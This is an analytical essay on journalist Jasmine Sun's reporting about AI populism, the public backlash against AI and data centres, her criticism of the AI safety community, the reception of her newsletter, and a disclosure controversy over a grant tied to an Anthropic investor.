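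The opponents make an odd coalition. Unions fear automation, social conservatives fear that chatbots will replace human relationships, and environmentalists object to data centres' energy use. Sun told Truex that she had sat in meetings where a strong progressive and an ally of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed to work together.

*AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, April 2026) defines AI populism as the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", which billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public. AI populists don't much care whether AI is useful. Sun gave Truex the example of Waymo, the robotaxi company, whose supporters cite its safety record, while its opponents often accept that record but object to lost jobs and corporate power. The definition helps to explain why people can use ChatGPT every day and still tell pollsters that they dislike AI.

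Sun also applies the term very broadly, to people who block data centres, artists who hunt for colleagues who use AI, and would-be assassins. She writes that "because AI" has become the new "because China", a justification for whatever a politician already wanted. A senator who uses AI to argue for an old tax plan may have no particular view of AI.

Public anger over AI varies by country. In China, where protest is risky, Sun found more resignation than resistance, though fear of job losses there has "shot up" over the past two years, according to *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (Sheehan, 2026).

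### The attacks on Altman and Gibson

Sun wrote the April essay after two attacks on Altman's home within four days. A man threw a Molotov cocktail at it, and then two other people shot at the door. Nobody was hurt. The week before, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

The note makes the motive for the Gibson shooting fairly clear. The Altman attacks fit Sun's definition less well. In April she said she didn't know exactly what had driven the attackers. She reported that the 20-year-old suspect in the firebombing had written about existential risk and joined a Pause AI online chat group, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. In August she told Silver that such fears had motivated the attempts on Altman's life. That would make the suspect's worries closer to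 those of the AI safety community than to those of people who oppose AI whatever it can do. But he had also described AI executives as "almost nothing like you", which is populist language. Sun offered no specific motive for the other two suspects, aged 23 and 25. She suspects that anger among young people with poor prospects played a part, but none of these details show that it did.

### A "grand bargain"

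Sun expects more trouble, citing Frey's book *The Technology Trap*, which argues that people tend to welcome inventions that let them do something new, such as the telescope, and to resist those that threaten their income, as the power loom did for hand weavers. She thinks the conflict over AI can end peacefully only through "some kind of grand bargain", a major policy plan that deals with the public's main fears and shares out the gains. In a footnote, she admits she doesn't yet know what it would contain.

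Sun gives her best explanation of the anger in the 80,000 Hours interview. When American factories brought in machines in the 20th century, managers often had to negotiate with unions, which could win safer work and wages tied to productivity. Most office workers now have no union, so nobody negotiates for them when an employer brings in AI. Sun thinks this is why people express their anger through online campaigns and violence instead.

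At a San Francisco fundraiser in February, the Democratic pollster David Shor presented polling in which 79% of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. A federal jobs guarantee was far more popular than a basic income. Sun half-jokingly suggested to 80,000 Hours that people should get a cheque with both Trump's name and OpenAI's on it. Money might calm people who fear for their wages but wouldn't do much for a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children, so one bargain may not satisfy such a mixed coalition.

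### Her case against the AI safety community

Sun blames the AI safety community for some of its own political weakness. She writes that it spent years "nearly exclusively" on existential risk and neglected everyday concerns such as mental health and jobs. She had found this herself when she raised job losses with safety people. She doesn't think technical research was a mistake, but she argues that a society in turmoil is a dangerous place to develop AI, however well the models behave.

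She also thinks the community talks without considering who is listening. Rationalists and effective altruists prize honesty even when it hurts them socially. Sun respects that, but says there are "multiple ways to say a true thing". She makes a similar criticism of AI executives, whose talk of human obsolescence was aimed at investors and recruits. Senator Bernie Sanders later made a viral video largely from clips of such talk. She says violence is an expected consequence of the more inflammatory safety writing, though safety writing didn't cause the attacks on Altman.

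Serious arguments support the safety community's priorities. A government can compensate someone who loses a job, or at least try again after a bad policy, but nobody can reverse extinction. Unions and child-safety groups have their own members and lobbyists, whereas few people worked on extinction risk before the safety community did. Politicians also have limited time, and Sun herself told 80,000 Hours that writing laws about data centres' water use would be a "total misallocation" of it.

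Candour also has practical advantages. Andy Masley, who leads an effective altruist group in Washington and worries about AI risk, wrote what Sun considers the best rebuttal of false claims about ChatGPT's water use, even though those claims hurt the industry. People who correct such claims are easier to believe when they warn of something worse. Tailoring the message can backfire. A conservative asked Sun whether doomers really cared about children or were pretending to because talk of extinction hadn't worked, and she replied that it was probably some of both.

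The community is split over whether to work with the populists. Sun says some people, including some at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, want alliances because the older interest groups have members and congressional contacts. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, joined Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, at a public discussion in February. Others fear that the populists will use up political attention on minor issues. The distrust is mutual. One social conservative told Sun he was open to a coalition but that people like him weren't sending their children "to a playdate at the polycule", a reference to the polyamorous households common among rationalists.

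Supporters of alliances got some encouragement in May, when Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Testing before release is a central demand of the safety community.

### The backlash before the midterms

Sun predicted in April that the fight over AI would get much nastier as the November 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential primaries approached. In February, possible Democratic presidential candidates who had used tax breaks to court data centres were already backing away from them, Axios reported in *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). By August, about 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, according to Silver, and the business-friendly governors of Texas and New York had taken steps to slow construction.

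That summer Sun spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan, and her findings there complicated her theory. People hardly mentioned AI unless she asked. They were angry at mayors and councils that had signed secrecy agreements with developers, sometimes leaving residents unaware of what was being built or for whom. This supports her claim that the backlash is more about power than technology. It also suggests that more open local government might calm some of it without a national bargain.

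She also found that labour was divided over data centres. The building trades unions were delighted with them, because they paid so well that sites were competing for workers. Only one Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin backed a moratorium, and Sun had heard that the others didn't want to upset those unions.

She told Silver that data centres were a top issue for voters who lived near one but a low priority for most others, and she didn't expect them to drive national races on their own. She thought AI would mainly add to existing anger about electricity bills and corruption. The midterm results alone are therefore a poor test of her April forecast, because a vote against a councillor who welcomed a data centre may be a vote against AI, higher bills or secret deals.

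## How the newsletter has been received

The AI safety community and other journalists have welcomed Sun's work. The accelerationists, investors and founders she writes about have said little about it in public, and there is little published criticism of her reporting. The main dispute, over a grant from an investor in Anthropic, began in late November 2026, days after *The New York Times* hired her.

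### The AI safety community

Of the groups Sun describes, 80,000 Hours has responded most fully. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Sun for the organization on 4 June 2026 and told listeners that she highly recommended the newsletter. Qureshi also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. She opens it with the man who feared that "the monkeys" would still be in charge after AGI, and calls some of Sun's findings "unsettling".

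That opening gives a lot of prominence to a view Sun considers rare, although the quotation includes her caveat that most people at the labs don't share it. Later the summary covers the low status of "doomers", but adds that the stigma does less harm to technical safety research. It ends with good news for people looking for work in the field, which suits an organisation that gives career advice. Policymakers and philanthropists now want more ideas about AI than experts can supply. Between her February and March visits to Washington, Sun saw policymakers go from dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots" to scrambling for a plan.

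Besides asking whether talk of AI replacing humans was just a pose, Qureshi challenged Sun on populism, which Qureshi thought might be bad for safety policy in three ways. Politicians were using AI to promote plans they already had, protesters were targeting data centres, and people who distrust AI executives may ignore their warnings about real dangers. Sun called the argument "very compelling", but replied that angry public politics might coexist with careful lawmaking, especially now that Anthropic's Mythos model and a row involving the Pentagon had made policy experts more worried about existential risk. However, legislators may not listen to those experts when voters are demanding something else.

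### Lab staff, investors and accelerationists

Most of the reaction from the labs has been private. After the *Times* published her essay on the permanent underclass, Sun wrote that she had received "nice notes" from researchers at every major lab, politicians of both parties, committed AI sceptics and "notoriously cranky economists". That is an impressive range, but Sun is the only source for the notes, and a researcher who disliked the essay had less reason to write to her.

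She was dismissive of her critics, writing that most either seemed to "struggle with basic reading comprehension" or were polite enough to disagree without naming her. She still answered several people who had argued against gloom about jobs around that time, while noting that most hadn't presented their arguments as replies to her.

David George of Andreessen Horowitz came closest to a direct rebuttal, with a blog post against the "permanent underclass" theory. He relied on the Jevons paradox and on the standard economic objection that people who fear automation wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work. He argues that machine labour will make the economy grow and create new jobs, as cheaper tools did for financial analysts and radiologists.

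Sun doubted that workers could retrain fast enough. She also replied that demand may grow less than George expects if most of the gains go to a few people. A billionaire has only 24 hours in a day and can hire only so many personal trainers, so much of the money will go into savings. She pointed to China, where low household spending keeps the service sector small. Her argument depends on how unequal the gains turn out to be, which governments can influence through taxes. She and George disagree less than the exchange suggests, because she doesn't believe in a permanent underclass either and worries mainly about the next few years.

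I have found no comparable reply to her portrait of accelerationists.

Sun has said the most about them on 80,000 Hours and the crypto podcast Bankless. On Bankless, she said that even accelerationists and AI executives admit how unsympathetic they look to the public.

### Podcasts and the press

Other journalists have mostly invited Sun to explain Silicon Valley to their audiences. Charlie Warzel did so on *The Atlantic*'s podcast Galaxy Brain in February 2026, and by April she was a contributing writer for the magazine. Ezra Klein had her on his *Times* podcast in August, three months after she used her newsletter to criticise his optimism about jobs. Both hosts work for publications that also publish Sun, so their interest is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. Truex, the China scholar, called her "a journalist by trade but an anthropologist at heart" and said the underclass essay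 went viral.

The hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, pressed her harder. In their episode *AI Populism*, released on 13 May 2026, Sun cited polling from David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 voter concerns but was rising faster than any other. Adams doubted that attacks on AI would win many votes. He recalled that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Senator Elizabeth Warren had promised to build an "anti-crypto army". He thought this had baffled ordinary voters because they cared about jobs and inflation.

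Sun answered that AI affects far more people. Few Americans regularly used cryptocurrency, and their employers didn't push them to, but many now encounter AI at work and some live near a data centre. AI executives also confirm their opponents' fears in a way that crypto executives never did. Dario Amodei, for example, has warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by 2030.

She also compared two political funds that the lobbyist Chris Lehane helped shape. Fairshake, the crypto industry's fund, scared candidates away from strict regulation while most voters hardly noticed it. Its AI counterpart, Leading the Future, attacked Alex Bores in New York, and he used the attacks in his own advertisements. Sun said he rose from about third place in the polls to roughly level with the leader. This is a good answer to Adams, though one congressional race can't show how the same message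 would do elsewhere in the country.

Hoffman, by contrast, thought 29th place understated the issue, because whole communities were turning up at town halls to oppose data centres and someone had attacked Altman's home. Sun agreed that the trend mattered more than the rank. Her reporting that summer partly supported Adams, since she found data centres were a low priority for most voters who didn't live near one.

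The conservative magazine City Journal discussed the word "underclass", which Sun had traced to workers displaced by postwar automation. Its article *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* recalls a later debate among scholars and in Congress, in which the underclass was a group whose poverty and behaviour reinforced each other in "a culture of dysfunction". The article treats Silicon Valley's reuse of the term as probably a coincidence. The older debate still matters to Sun's argument, because if long unemployment changes how people live, a government cheque may not undo the damage.

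### Readers in China and America

People in China also read the *Times* essay, and Sun quoted some of them in translation in her May newsletter post. An analysis on the messaging app WeChat contrasted Silicon Valley's worry about inequality with a Chinese "save yourself" mentality. According to the analysis, Chinese articles tell readers either that AI is powerful and they should learn it quickly, or that it is terrifying and they should get on board quickly. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, one user argued that replacing someone who earns 3,000 yuan a month would be unprofitable, while American jobs paying over $100,000 a year were the most exposed.

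Another WeChat user trusted the Chinese state to distribute the wealth from AI and mocked the idea that America would do the same. Sun replied that China's welfare system is much less generous than America's. She chose these comments herself, and the Chinese government restricts online pessimism about the economy, so they are weak evidence of what people there think. They do show that the fear she described in San Francisco depends partly on American salaries.

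The few comments under the essays come from people who already read her, but some contain better objections than the press has made. One reader of the April essay on populism thought it "too narrow" to say that AI had a narrative problem. The reader saw the anger as part of a longer revolt against big technology companies and the market logic that drives them, and argued that it makes little difference whether people prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, because even executives with scruples will join the race.

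The first part is a little unfair, since the same essay calls for redistribution and says that better talking points won't console an illustrator who loses work. Sun has also moved closer to the reader's position. In June she told 80,000 Hours that marketing could no longer win the public back and that people would need material benefits or a visible medical breakthrough. The second part is a more serious challenge, because Sun's case for studying the builders depends on their convictions making a difference.

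A second reader criticized the essay for overlooking environmental harm. Sun had imagined a future in which AI damages society before it is good enough to solve climate change, and the reader replied that data centres are already making climate change worse. The reader also found it "somewhat meaningless and disingenuous" to understand violence against powerful elites while disapproving of it. The environmental criticism has some merit, since the essay treats environmentalists as one more interest group and hardly discusses their argument. The criticism about violence is much weaker, because explaining why someone threw a firebomb doesn't commit a writer to approving of it, and Sun called the attacks horrifying.

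A reader who identified with people in China commented on the May post that much of the bad job market there comes from the post-pandemic slump and the growing number of graduates, and that AI is making it worse. Sun had made a similar argument about graduates, so the comment was more a friendly addition than a correction.

### The move to *The New York Times*

Kathleen Kingsbury announced the hiring on 17 November 2026. According to the announcement in Editor and Publisher, Sun will write a weekly newsletter on AI, help shape the paper's editorials on technology and other subjects, and appear on Opinion's shows and occasionally as a guest on the relaunched podcast Hard Fork. Kingsbury praised her for making AI "legible to experts and newcomers alike", for knowing Silicon Valley from the inside, and for following the backlash against data centres long before it became a story in the midterms.

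The next day, the *Times* published an essay by Sun on what she had learned from a year of talking to Anthropic employees. She discussed their views on AI safety and asked whether the company could keep to its mission after selling shares to the public. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each that same day.

The financial blog ZeroHedge then reported that Sun had received $50,000 in the first half of 2026 from the Omidyar Network's residency for reporters, and that the network owns shares in Anthropic. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) retold the story in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026). The network had paid $1.5 million for its shares in March 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling them, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The *Times* essay didn't mention the connection. Strom's *NYTimes* (2026), on the conservative site HotAir, also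 attacked the *Times* for not disclosing what the headline called "Anthropic funding".

That phrase is misleading, because the grant came from one of Anthropic's investors, not from Anthropic. 凤凰网 also noted that there was no direct evidence of investors influencing the essay. Still, disclosure lets readers judge a possible conflict for themselves, and an essay about Anthropic's character, published on the day the company priced its shares, was an obvious place for it. Sun had thanked the Omidyar Network on her newsletter's "about" page, so she wasn't hiding the grant. But a *Times* reader would have had to find that page, and the acknowledgement there didn't mention the Anthropic shares.

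The Omidyar Network replied that its resident reporters have full editorial autonomy. This addresses the concern about interference but doesn't explain why the disclosure was missing. ZeroHedge's story included no response from the *Times*.

ZeroHedge raised a second connection, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of Tarbell's main funders is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said it had paid for an August article by Sun on data centres, which disclosed the grant, but not for the Anthropic essay. This addresses most of the complaint about Tarbell, and the August article shows that such a disclosure is easy to add.

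In June, Sun had told 80,000 Hours that a journalist employed by an AI lab is "correctly seen as a shill". A grant from a lab's investor is a much weaker tie than a salary from the lab. Independent work on AI pays poorly, and philanthropies can make up for that, but the reporters they fund will keep facing this problem when the philanthropies or their founders hold shares in AI companies.

A salary from the *Times* should reduce Sun's need for such grants. Kingsbury's announcement explained why the paper hired Sun but not why she gave up her independence, so money is only a plausible motive.

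Kingsbury didn't say whether jasmi.news would continue. Sun's weekly newsletter for the *Times* will cover the same subject as jasmi.news, which her subscribers pay for. When she joined *The Atlantic* in April, Sun told jasmi.news readers to expect faster, less polished posts whenever she was busy with a bigger story.
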